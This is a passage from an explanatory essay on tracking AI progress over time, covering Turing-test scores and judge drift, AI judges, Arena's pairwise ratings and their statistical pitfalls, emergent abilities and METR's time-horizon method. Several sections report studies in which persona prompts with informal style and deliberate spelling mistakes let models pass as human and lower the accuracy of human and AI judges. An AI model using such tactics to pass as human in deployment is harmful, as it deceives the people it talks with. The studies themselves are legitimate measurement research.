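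Changes in the prompt alone could make scores rise or fall over the years. In Rathi and colleagues' study, transcript readers called GPT-4o human 30% of the time when its prompt only told it to persuade the interrogator, 64% when it had a sarcastic, moody persona, and 84% when it wrote informally with spelling mistakes. Researchers usually try several prompts and use the best in the main experiment. A score can therefore rise from one year to the next because researchers tried more prompts or learned from earlier papers which ones work. It can also fall if a new model gets an old prompt, as GPT-5 did when it was given GPT-4.5's persona.

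The gaps in the series are hard to fill later, because once a company withdraws a model that runs only on its own computers, outsiders can no longer test it. GPT-4.5 has the best five-minute score, but nobody knows how it would have done in fifteen-minute games.

### Judges who learn

Even if a careful tester had used one protocol and one set of models from the start, the human judges would still have changed. Jones and Bergen quote the writer Brian Christian, who served as a human witness in a Turing test contest. He predicted that the year to watch would be the one after machines first passed, when people would try to win the title back.

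The evidence on whether judges learn is mixed. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) concludes from earlier two-party tests that experienced judges and people familiar with language models detect machines better. In the three-party games, knowledge of language models made no consistent difference. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answer but not the human's. Rathi and colleagues' readers didn't improve over 50 transcripts, but nobody told them whether their verdicts were right, so they had little to learn from.

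None of these studies followed people over several years, which a forecaster would need. Judges could get better or worse at spotting machines over that time. When a new model drops an old giveaway, such as long answers, judges who still rely on it do badly, and the model scores better than it will once people have noticed its new habits.

The small difference between live judges and readers suggests that a tester could measure this drift by storing conversations and having new people read them. If readers in 2025 were right 60% of the time and readers in 2030 are right 70% of the time about the same conversations, judges have improved. The tester could use that difference to adjust the scores of new machines. The adjustment would be imperfect, because better judges also ask better questions, and the stored conversations contain only the questions people thought of in 2025. Readers agreed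 with the original interrogator's verdict only 68% of the time, so the tester would need many readers for each conversation.

### The ceiling at human level

Even with a perfect protocol and unchanging judges, the score would have a ceiling. If a machine's conversations were just like those of a randomly chosen human witness, judges could only guess, so the machine would win 50% of its games and have a rating of zero. If its engineers then made it a far better mathematician, it would have to hide the improvement, and its rating would still be zero. Chess ratings have a ceiling too, but it lies at perfect play, far above the best human players.

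GPT-4.5's rating of +171 seems to exceed this ceiling. A machine can do that by imitating the most convincing people or by fitting judges' mistaken ideas about how people talk, but better judges would take those points away. A judge who knew exactly how people converse would notice if a witness was too typical to be a real person, and no machine could expect to win more than 50% of the games she judged.

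If interrogators improve, the best machines' ratings should fall towards zero, even if the machines keep getting better at everything else. A forecaster who saw only the ratings might think progress had reversed.

A large study supports the view that imitation and ability are separate. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. The three language tasks were captioning images, associating words and holding conversations. The other three were naming the main colour in a scene, listing the objects in it and predicting where people would look. In 72,191 tests, judges then decided whether responses came from a human or a machine. A system's success at imitating people had almost no correlation with its performance on conventional measures of AI.

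Most of the tests used a single response or a fixed conversation, which is why Zhang and colleagues call them "Turing-like". In their one live test, judges questioned a human and a machine. The judges were always right about GPT-3.5-Turbo but sometimes wrong about LLaMA-3-70B, a newer model that the researchers used without its safeguards. So imitation improved between these two models, even though ability and imitation were almost unrelated across all 37.

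### Fixed rules, expert judges and longer conversations

The easiest way to make studies comparable is to agree on one protocol, with the same test length, pay, instructions and kind of participant each time. Testers could also include two old machines, such as ELIZA and LLaMa-3.1, in every round as reference points. If both lost 40 points from one round to the next, the judges or the human witnesses had probably changed, and the tester could add about 40 points to every other machine's rating. This correction assumes that judges improve equally against all machines, which they may not, since learning to spot the phrases that one model overuses doesn't help a judge spot ELIZA.

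A fixed protocol also needs a rule about prompts, and there seems to be no good one. Giving every model the same prompt favours models that suit that prompt, but if each team writes its own, the score partly measures how much effort the team put into writing it.

Expert judges would make the test harder. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, paying for correct answers, or letting interrogators practise with feedback. Machines that now score around zero would probably drop below it, leaving them room to improve. But experts learn faster than other people, so their judgements would probably drift more, and a tester would have to train new experts to the same standard every year.

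*Who are you?* uses a different kind of expert judge: people who know the person being imitated. The researchers built a system to imitate one member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues then chatted with the system and the real person about a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper. They picked the real person 13 times, so the system won 35% of its games, for a rating of −108. With only 20 games, its true rating could be anywhere from −267 to +52. In another ten games, the system played against friends who were also trying to imitate the person, and won seven. Imitating a particular person is harder than imitating people in general, but even a perfect imitation would win only half of its games against the original.

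Longer conversations should also help judges. If every minute supplied the same amount of new evidence, d′ would double when a conversation became four times as long, but real conversations don't seem to work that way. Among Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, those with more messages were no more likely to end in a correct verdict. Perhaps interrogators who keep making small talk learn little from the extra minutes. Long games also take a lot of participants' time, 800 hours for four hundred one-hour games with a single machine.

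### AI judges

AI judges would be much cheaper than human judges, and a tester could in principle keep one unchanged for decades. Study results conflict on whether AI judges do the job well.

*KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026) describes a study at Paris Cité University in which seven language models, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as interrogators. Each could ask a witness up to ten questions. On average, they gave AI witnesses an 88% probability of being human and real people 78%. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the interrogators identified the AI witness in three of the 98 games that had one. Those three AI witnesses had minimal instructions. The interrogators identified none of the AI witnesses that had detailed instructions to keep up a consistent personality and make occasional small mistakes.

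AI judges also did badly with speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that nine models correctly classified 45% of dialogues on average, compared with 73% for people, and the best model reached 63%. Several models called most dialogues human, much as GPT-4o did with Rathi and colleagues' transcripts.

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Inverse Turing Bench*. They gave newer models 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games and asked which of the two had a human witness. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, while the original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. Comparing two conversations side by side probably helped, because the models couldn't call every witness human. Newer models tended to be better judges. On the same pairs, GPT-3.5 was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 48%.

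The persona prompt made these judges less accurate too. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% against machines without a persona to 59% against machines with one, GPT-5.5's from 93% to 58%, and people's from 69% to 40%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how predictable each word is, was right 89% of the time overall and stayed accurate against personas. But it identified ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, in only 59% of pairs, whereas both language models identified it every time. With GPTZero as the judge, ELIZA would rank as the most humanlike machine in the study.

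Training a judge on examples makes it much more accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' study, simple classifiers were better judges than people on most tasks. In word association, the AI judge recognised 91% of machine responses and people recognised 47%, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* The comparison favoured the AI judges, because the researchers had trained most of them on labelled examples and given the people no training. When people received feedback and a classifier learned from only as many examples as they saw, people were better at judging colour estimates, but the classifier was still better on object detection and on predicting where people look.

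Accurate AI judges may also respond to things no human would notice. A classifier could detect a machine because it uses slightly too many commas, even if the machine deceives everyone it talks to. The classifier's verdict is useful for detecting bots, but human verdicts matter more for forecasting fraud, at least as long as victims read messages without software to help them.

AI judges also improve along with the machines they judge. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people found GPT-5's answers harder than GPT-4's to tell from human ones. But a tester who always used the newest GPT model as the judge would have found GPT-5's answers far easier to tell from human ones, and might have concluded that machines were becoming less humanlike. Keeping the same old judge would avoid this, as long as its owner doesn't withdraw it. Using a downloadable model reduces that risk, but Kimi K2.6, one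 of those that Hager and colleagues tried, judged only about 57% of the pairs correctly.

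## Rating AI systems by head-to-head contests

Chess programs' ratings could rise far above the human level because the programs play each other. Researchers now compare language models in a similar way, by giving two of them the same request and recording whose answer is better. This removes the human witness used in the Turing test, so scores are no longer capped at human level. But the winner is less clear than in chess, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

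### Inferring strengths from results

Most of these contests use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength, β, and uses the difference in strength to predict how often A beats B:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

This is Elo's curve in different units, with one unit of β worth about 174 rating points. Elo's rule adjusts the ratings after every game, so they depend on the order of the games, whereas the Bradley–Terry method uses all the results at once to find the strengths that make those results most probable. The Bradley–Terry method suits language models because a model stays the same until its developer changes it.

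Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 contests, B beats C in 75 of 100, and A beats C in 80 of 100. Under the model, the first two results imply that A beats C 90 times, so no set of ratings fits all three results exactly. The best-fitting ratings put A 149 points above B and B 149 points above C, which predicts 70 wins for A over B, 70 for B over C, and 85 for A over C. If A and C had never met, the model would have predicted 90 wins for A, and there would have been no results to show that this was too many.

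Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes how researchers compared several rating methods. They gave each method part of a set of results and checked how well its ranking matched the rest. Glicko, a method used in e-sports, was the most consistent, especially when some models had many more comparisons than others. Bradley–Terry could be accurate too, but only when comparisons were spread evenly across models.

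### Nine million votes

The best-known contest of this kind is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of them before seeing their names. The founders described the site in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) and released 100,000 votes with it. By 22 November 2026, Arena had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a rating of 1,527, and the model in fifteenth place had 1,493. On Elo's scale, a gap of 34 points means voters should prefer the leader about 55% of the time.

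The list still includes models from 2023, so it can show progress over several years. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, is in 307th place, below a small IBM model rated 1,305. The best model is therefore at least 222 points above GPT-4. That is a gain of at least 60 points a year, not far from the 50 a year that chess programs gained. But a model with a 222-point lead wins only 78% of votes. Many people ask for things that GPT-4 could already do well, such as a birthday message, and a much more capable model has little room to do better on these requests.

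The top of the list suggests that this problem is getting worse. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined in February 2026, has 1,503 points, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, has 1,502. The company's six highest-rated models are within 6 points of each other. Visitors with everyday questions probably can no longer tell which model is better. Extrapolating from these ratings would therefore suggest that Anthropic had made no progress in nine months, even if its models had improved. Comparing models with each other instead of with a human witness removes one limit on the scores, but the voters' ability to tell models apart still limits them.

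The ratings also depend on what people ask. On the same day, the leader had 1,549 points in Arena's software category, only one point ahead of the next model, compared with a lead of seven points overall. Ratings are much less precise in categories with few votes. In LMArena's *Text Arena* (Arena was called LMArena in 2025), the leader of one list had 377 votes and a margin of error of 33 points, so its true place could have been anywhere from 1st to 23rd.

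### Testing many versions and publishing one

Willison (2025) wrote that investors were using Arena's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investments. That gives companies a strong reason to look for ways to score well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at Cohere, Princeton and elsewhere, objected that companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. It found that Meta had tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4.

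A company can gain from this even if all the versions are equally good. In an example accompanying *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, some leading models had margins of error of about 16 points, or a standard error of about 8. Among 27 equally good versions with that standard error, the luckiest would score about 16 points too high on average, which is almost half the gap between first and fifteenth place today.

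Arena's *FAQ* defends private testing by arguing that companies try out many versions internally anyway, and that Arena gives the public a say in which ones they release. Arena sells evaluations to those companies, so it is not neutral. But it made a useful change in September 2025. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, a model that was first tested anonymously is now labelled "preliminary" until it has enough votes from after its public release.

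New votes correct for luck, because a lucky version is unlikely to be lucky again, but a version that suits voters' tastes without being more capable will still be rated too high. In the example in LMArena's post, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked ninth, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the November 2026 list, Gemini 2.5 Flash is 161st and the standard version of Maverick is 260th. Part of this difference may come from a correction for style, which the example did not use.

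### Correcting for style

People may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out, even if it isn't more accurate. *VisionArena* (2024) explains that Arena finds its ratings with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, which makes it easy to add other influences to the formula. With length added, the exponent becomes −(β_A − β_B + γL), where L is how much longer A's answer is than B's and γ is the effect of length on votes.

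Suppose systems A and B are equally good, but A writes longer answers and wins 60% of the votes. The plain model puts A 70 points ahead. If longer answers also win 60% of the votes in other contests between equally good systems, the extended model attributes A's success to length and gives A and B the same rating.

Arena can only correct for influences it has thought of and measured. In May 2026 it added corrections for two more, after finding that some voters favoured the answer on the left and that models did better in conversations begun by another model from the same company. The right correction can also differ between tasks. Arena stopped correcting for style in its contest for search tools when it found that style affected those votes differently. And sometimes an answer is longer because it is more complete, so correcting for length takes away credit the model deserved.

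Careless voters also distort the ratings. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) showed that arbitrary votes can change models' rankings. Random votes also shrink the gaps between ratings. If one voter in five clicked at random, a true lead of 222 points would shrink to about 169. A growing share of careless voters would therefore look like a slowdown in AI progress. Arena now removes votes from people with unusual voting patterns. Chess testers don't have this problem because the rules decide who has won.

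### Three models in a circle

Even careful voters can produce results that no single rating describes. Imagine three models and three equally large groups of voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | A | B | C |
| Students | B | C | A |
| Writers | C | A | B |

Programmers and writers prefer A to B, so A beats B with two-thirds of the votes. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the totals form a cycle.

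If every pair meets equally often, each model wins half its contests, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts 50% for each pair. If A and C never meet, the error is larger. Bradley–Terry then rates A 241 points above C and predicts that A would win 80% of the votes against C, when it would actually win 33%.

The ratings can also move when no model has changed. If programmers become half of all voters and the other groups shrink to a quarter each, A's rating rises to about 60 points above B's and 119 above C's. Something like this may have happened on Arena in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into contests. The requests in these chats were longer, harder and more often about coding. In chess, by contrast, the game stays the same from year to year.

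### Models that imitate each other

Another kind of contest keeps Turing's idea of imitation but involves no people. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) call it the Generalized Turing Test in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*. Model B questions an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or a model A instructed to imitate B. B then decides whether the partner was a copy of itself. A passes against B if B is right no more than half the time, plus a small allowance.

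A strong model should be able to imitate a weak one, but not the other way round. B makes up the questions as it goes, so there is no fixed list to memorise, and better models may ask harder questions.

Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 trials with nine models, covering every combination of imitator and judge. They calculated three scores for each model:

- The fooling score is the share of trials in which other models accepted it as one of their own.
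- The distinguishing score is the share of its verdicts that were correct when it was the judge, with its own copies and imitators counting equally.
- The Turing Score is the average of the other two.

The last column below gives each model's place among the nine on an index of AI ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Fooling | Distinguishing | Turing Score | Outside rank |
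|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 81% | 77% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 77% | 75% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 55% | 73% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 68% | 71% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 57% | 66% | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 57% | 58% | 57% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 45% | 47% | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 40% | 51% | 45% | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 38% | 51% | 45% | 9 |

The two rankings match except for two swapped pairs of neighbouring models. That is impressive for a test with no questions about any particular subject. But the nine models differ so much in size and ability that many tests would put them in roughly this order. A forecaster needs to measure much smaller differences, such as those between one year's best model and the next year's.

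GPT-5.4's scores show why a single average can mislead. It fooled other models 91% of the time, but only 55% of its own verdicts were correct, little better than guessing. Most of its errors came from rejecting its own copies, which it recognised in 7 of 39 trials. It caught about 92% of imitators, but answering "not me" every time would have caught all of them. Even after correcting for its tendency to answer "not me", it was a poor judge, with a d′ of about 0.5, compared with about 2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

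A poor judge also makes it easy for others to pass. Ministral 8B, the weakest model in the table, convinced Qwen3 32B that it was another Qwen in 24 of 25 trials, and Qwen convinced Ministral that it was another Ministral in 23 of 25. These results depend more on the judges than on the imitators' abilities.

### Longer conversations and forbidden clues

Mitropolsky and colleagues varied the length of the conversation for five pairs of models. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude was right 40% of the time with one question and 90% with three or more. When the roles were reversed, Gemini was right 20% of the time with one question and 70–80% with three to five. More questions didn't help Ministral, a weak judge, catch Gemini. A fixed conversation length is as important here as in human Turing tests, because good and bad judges are harder to tell apart when conversations are short.

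Claude did less well in the main experiment, where it could ask up to 40 questions but caught Gemini in only 22 of 40 trials, possibly because it could stop as soon as it was confident. In the experiment on length, it had to use all its questions before answering.

The models' questions also cast doubt on what the test measures. Of the conversations that included a recognisable test question, 88.5% had at least one about identity or style, and 62.6% had at least one about a subject such as maths, science or coding. Only 7.2% included questions that tested subject knowledge or reasoning but none about identity or style.

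In a further experiment, the judges had to ignore style and identity and ask about substance. Claude Opus 4.6 then caught Qwen3 32B in 7 of 25 trials, down from 24 of 25, and Gemini in 1 of 25, down from 22 of 40. When Claude was also told to ask the hardest questions it could check, it caught Qwen in 15 trials and Gemini in 5. Results for most other pairs changed less, and Claude still caught Ministral in 24 of 25 trials. Mitropolsky and colleagues conclude that style matters for some pairs but doesn't explain all the results. Claude, though, seems to have recognised two of its three rivals in that experiment mainly by their style.

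A capable model might also fail because it has never encountered the model it has to imitate. In a variant with 945 trials, the imitator could first talk to a copy of its target. This made Gemini's imitation of Claude almost perfect, but some other imitations got worse, apparently because the imitator exaggerated a few of its target's habits. No amount of ability would help against a target that asks for a password known only to its copies, unless the imitator could get the password from a copy beforehand.

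### When passing doesn't carry over

If A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, one would expect A to be able to pass as C (that is, the relation should be transitive). With no allowance above 50%, the results of Mitropolsky and colleagues were transitive in just under 60% of such chains. Some of the failures may be due to chance, since most pairs had only 25 trials, but the relation doesn't give a reliable ranking.

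One reason is that the judge changes. A has to convince B in one game and C in the other, and C may notice things that B misses. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that the relation is approximately transitive under certain conditions. One condition is that B, when judging, sometimes starts a new game by asking its partner to imitate C. They don't claim that today's models do this. Using a single judge for all the games makes transitivity easier to prove, but the result then depends on the choice of judge.

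The Turing Score works around the problem by averaging over all opponents, as a chess rating does. It can always rank the models, but the disagreements between pairs remain, and the score would change with a different set of nine models.

### Keeping old systems in the pool

Scores that depend on the opponents are especially unhelpful for tracking progress over time. Suppose three companies each release a new model every year, and each new model is 100 points stronger than the same company's last one. If testers include only the current models and set their average rating at 1,500 each year, the best model may stay at 1,530 for a decade, even though it is 1,000 points stronger than the same company's model from ten years earlier.

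A score that looks more concrete can have the same defect. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a contest in which people compare video games written by AI systems, reports each system's expected win rate against an average opponent. The mean of these scores is always 50%, however good or bad the games are.

The remedy is to keep some of last year's models in the contest and hold their ratings fixed. The new models should beat their predecessors 64% of the time, so their average rating rises to 1,600, and to 1,700 the year after. Eventually the new models win almost every contest against the oldest ones, so those contests provide little information. The testers then need to link the oldest and newest models through a chain of models from the years between, and errors build up along it. Over nine links, independent random errors of 10 points each typically produce a total error of about 30 points, while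 overstating progress by 10 points at every link makes the total 90 points too high.

Arena keeps old contests in its calculations, even those involving models it has retired, so its list can still compare GPT-4 with Gemini 4 Carbon. But it can't collect new votes for retired models, so these comparisons depend partly on what people asked, and how they voted, years ago. Chess testers can rerun an old program at any time, but Arena can do this only with downloadable models, such as LLaMA 13B. Such models therefore make the best reference points, as they would in a repeated Turing test.

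Ratings from separate calculations can't be compared, as with chess lists. The top model in the LMArena example from July 2025 had 1,124 points, and the leader of the small LMArena list five months later had 1,518, but the 394-point difference doesn't measure a gain.

### More than one game

Even with honest votes, no cycles and a good set of old models, testers would have to decide which tasks to include. *The Turing Ratio*, a 2003 proposal by Hassan Masum, Steffen Christensen and Franz Oppacher, compares machines with people on each task separately, using a scale that continues above human performance, such as ratings from pairwise games. It then combines the results, weighting each task by how common and important it is. It also proposes tracking such measures over time.

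They also wanted to measure what they called intelligence amplification, the benefit from a computation relative to what people invested in it, including hardware and programmers' time. This would help a forecaster tell whether a company had raised its score by finding a better method or by spending more.

The hardest part is choosing the weights. Suppose the best system gains 200 points in coding and none in anything else. The overall gain is 40 points if coding has a weight of 20%, and 80 points if it has a weight of 40%. Neither figure is wrong, but the second makes progress look twice as fast. Changing the weights between years is worse, because the overall score can then rise even if no system has improved.

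Changing the definition of a task has the same effect. In June 2026 Arena started ranking AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) partly by signs of how well their work went, rather than by votes alone. One measure rewarded agents for fixing a mistake after a user had corrected them. An agent that made no mistakes got no credit, so Arena changed the measure in September. In October it also changed its measure of command-line tool use, which moved many models' scores. Both changes seem sensible, but they make old and new scores impossible to compare unless someone recalculates the old ones.

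Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar problem, because people don't buy the same things every year. They price a fixed basket of goods for a time, then replace it and compare the old and new baskets over the same period. AI testers could do the same with tasks by running both the old and new sets on the same systems before switching.

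## Building a trend from pass-or-fail tasks

Testers who have chosen a set of tasks don't need opponents or voters. They can record whether a system passes or fails each task. This is the coarsest possible score, but enough results can still show a trend if the testers know how hard each task is.

### One threshold and many

A single pass-or-fail test yields only one date, when a machine first passes it. If someone had tracked computer chess only by checking each year whether a program had beaten the world champion in a match, the answer would have been "not yet" for forty years, from 1957 to 1996, and "yes" in 1997. Those forty "not yet" answers are equally consistent with steady improvement and with a long standstill followed by a leap.

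Pass-or-fail results are also a poor basis for a forecast. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success from past results alone, gives 1/(n + 2) after n failures in a row. After forty yearly failures, that is 1/42, or about 2.4%. The estimate falls with each failure, so for chess it was lowest just before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, when programs were stronger than ever.

Repeating the test gives a pass rate instead of a single verdict, but this helps only near the passing threshold. By Elo's formula, a player 800 points behind an opponent scores 1%, and a player 600 points behind scores 3%. Over a hundred games, that is a difference of two points, which chance can easily hide. At the old rate of 50 points a year, the 200-point improvement would take four years, and a tester could miss it. A machine that is far from passing the Turing test can improve unnoticed in the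 same way.

Using several thresholds solves this problem. A tester could choose five opponents, rated 1600, 2000, 2400, 2800 and 3200, and record only when a program first plays as well as each. According to the Swedish list, the dates would be no later than 1984, 1990, 1997, 2006 and 2008. On a graph, these five yes-or-no results would show most of what the full list shows, because the tester knows how far apart the opponents are.

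Researchers have to work out the difficulty of tasks such as fixing a bug in a program, because these tasks have no Elo rating. They do this either by timing how long people take or by looking at which systems fail.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities of language models, which are absent in small models and appear abruptly above a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example. If abilities really appear this way, they can't be predicted from earlier scores.

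Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". A task with ten steps shows how this can happen. If a model has to get every step right, and mistakes on different steps are independent, its chance of completing the task is its accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power:

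| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a model succeeds at each step 50% of the time and each new version adds ten percentage points, the first three versions would almost always fail the whole task, and the next two would complete it 11% and 35% of the time. Someone who saw only the whole-task results might think the model had suddenly learned to do the task.

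A forecaster who knows that the task has ten such steps can undo the effect by taking the tenth root of the success rate, which turns 35% back into 90%. But this works only if the model succeeds at least once. In twenty attempts, a model with 60% accuracy per step would most likely fail every time, as would a model with 10%.

The same thing can happen without separate steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score that rises smoothly with model size, and a benchmark that records a pass whenever the score is above a threshold. The recorded result flips from fail to pass at one size, even though the hidden score doesn't jump there.

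Turing's addition problem shows why the finer score isn't always the right one. His witness got five of the six digits right, which scores 83% if each digit is marked separately and zero if the answer is marked as a whole. A researcher who wants early signs of progress should count digits, but a bookkeeper needs all six, so for her the jump from useless to reliable is real. A forecaster should probably extrapolate the finer score and then convert it into the score that matters to the user.

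### Jumps that remain

Other researchers have found jumps that finer scoring doesn't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested saved copies of partly trained models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. They scored the models by accuracy and also by the probability each model assigned to the correct answer, which can change by tiny amounts. Both scores began to improve only after the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level.

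*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a different kind of jump. In its experiments, models that started from different random values were trained to add numbers, then tested on longer sums. Their scores fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous scale. If greater size only makes a model more likely to land in the better cluster, the average over many training runs could rise gradually with size, but a company that trains one large model would still see a jump.

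Researchers also disagree about how to define a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide whether scores had jumped. The formula divides the total gain by a typical gain between neighbouring models. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the typical gain is 10, which gives 8.5. That is too low to count as emergent, though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and some translation, where it finds jumps however the answers are scored.

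*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that some genuine jumps could exist. It also found abrupt changes in several continuous measures during training. So a sudden rise in a pass rate is weak evidence of a sudden change in a model, but a smooth score doesn't guarantee smooth progress.

### METR's method

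METR's time horizon combines many pass-or-fail results into one number by measuring each task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. As METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can.

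The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR's suite has 228 tasks and people typically made about four attempts at each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

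Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times. METR records whether it succeeds, and ignores how long it takes. A curve then relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is higher for stronger agents, and β sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. The chance is 50% where the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). With β at 0.6 and a time horizon of one hour, the curve gives these predictions:

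| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

This is the same curve as Elo's, with tasks as the opponents. In this example, doubling a task's length raises its rating by about 104 points.

The 80% horizon here is 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found about the same ratio. But METR (2026) warns that the two horizons are not fully independent, because both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the agent has got no worse at any task.

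Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the same task six times therefore provides much less information than running six different tasks.

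Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on an axis where each doubling of the horizon takes up the same space. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR calculates the horizons without using the release dates. The steady growth therefore comes from the data, and the method would have shown a plateau if there had been one.

### From four minutes to 27 hours

These are some of the horizons that METR has estimated, using two versions of its task suite:

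| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds new, harder tasks. It estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. It also estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's original data for 2019 to 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

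Kinniment and colleagues also included work that a computer can't score. In one task, models had to design a new AI evaluation for METR to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A pass-or-fail score would show no progress on the design task, but METR's staff used finer grades that do show an improvement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 has reached "borderline above the bar". These grades only rank performance, and there are too few such tasks to fit a curve.

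### Difficulty without a clock

Plotting horizons by their doublings is most useful if every doubling is about equally hard for AI systems. Checking this requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from a clock. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people who answer them together. In its simplest form, someone with ability *a* passes a question of difficulty *d* with probability

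P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − d)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, except that systems compete against questions instead of each other. Researchers fit it to the results in the same way.

This method can even compare systems that have never taken the same test. Suppose system A passes half of an old set of tasks, system B passes 88% of the old set and half of a new one, and system C passes 88% of the new set. Under the formula, a rise from 50% to 88% corresponds to about two units of ability, so B is two units above A, and C is two above B. C should therefore pass about 98% of the old set, which it has never taken. This comparison depends on B's scores. If B had seen the answers to the old set, we would overestimate its ability, and therefore also the difficulty of the new set and the ability of C.

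Nguyen and Fithian applied a more elaborate version to METR's results for 26 AI systems. Over most of the range, difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling of the time humans needed, but from 2 to 30 minutes it hardly rose at all. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's graph.

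This doesn't overturn the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the estimated abilities without converting them into time, and after rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. Nobody knows whether the relation between time and difficulty stays regular for tasks that take weeks.

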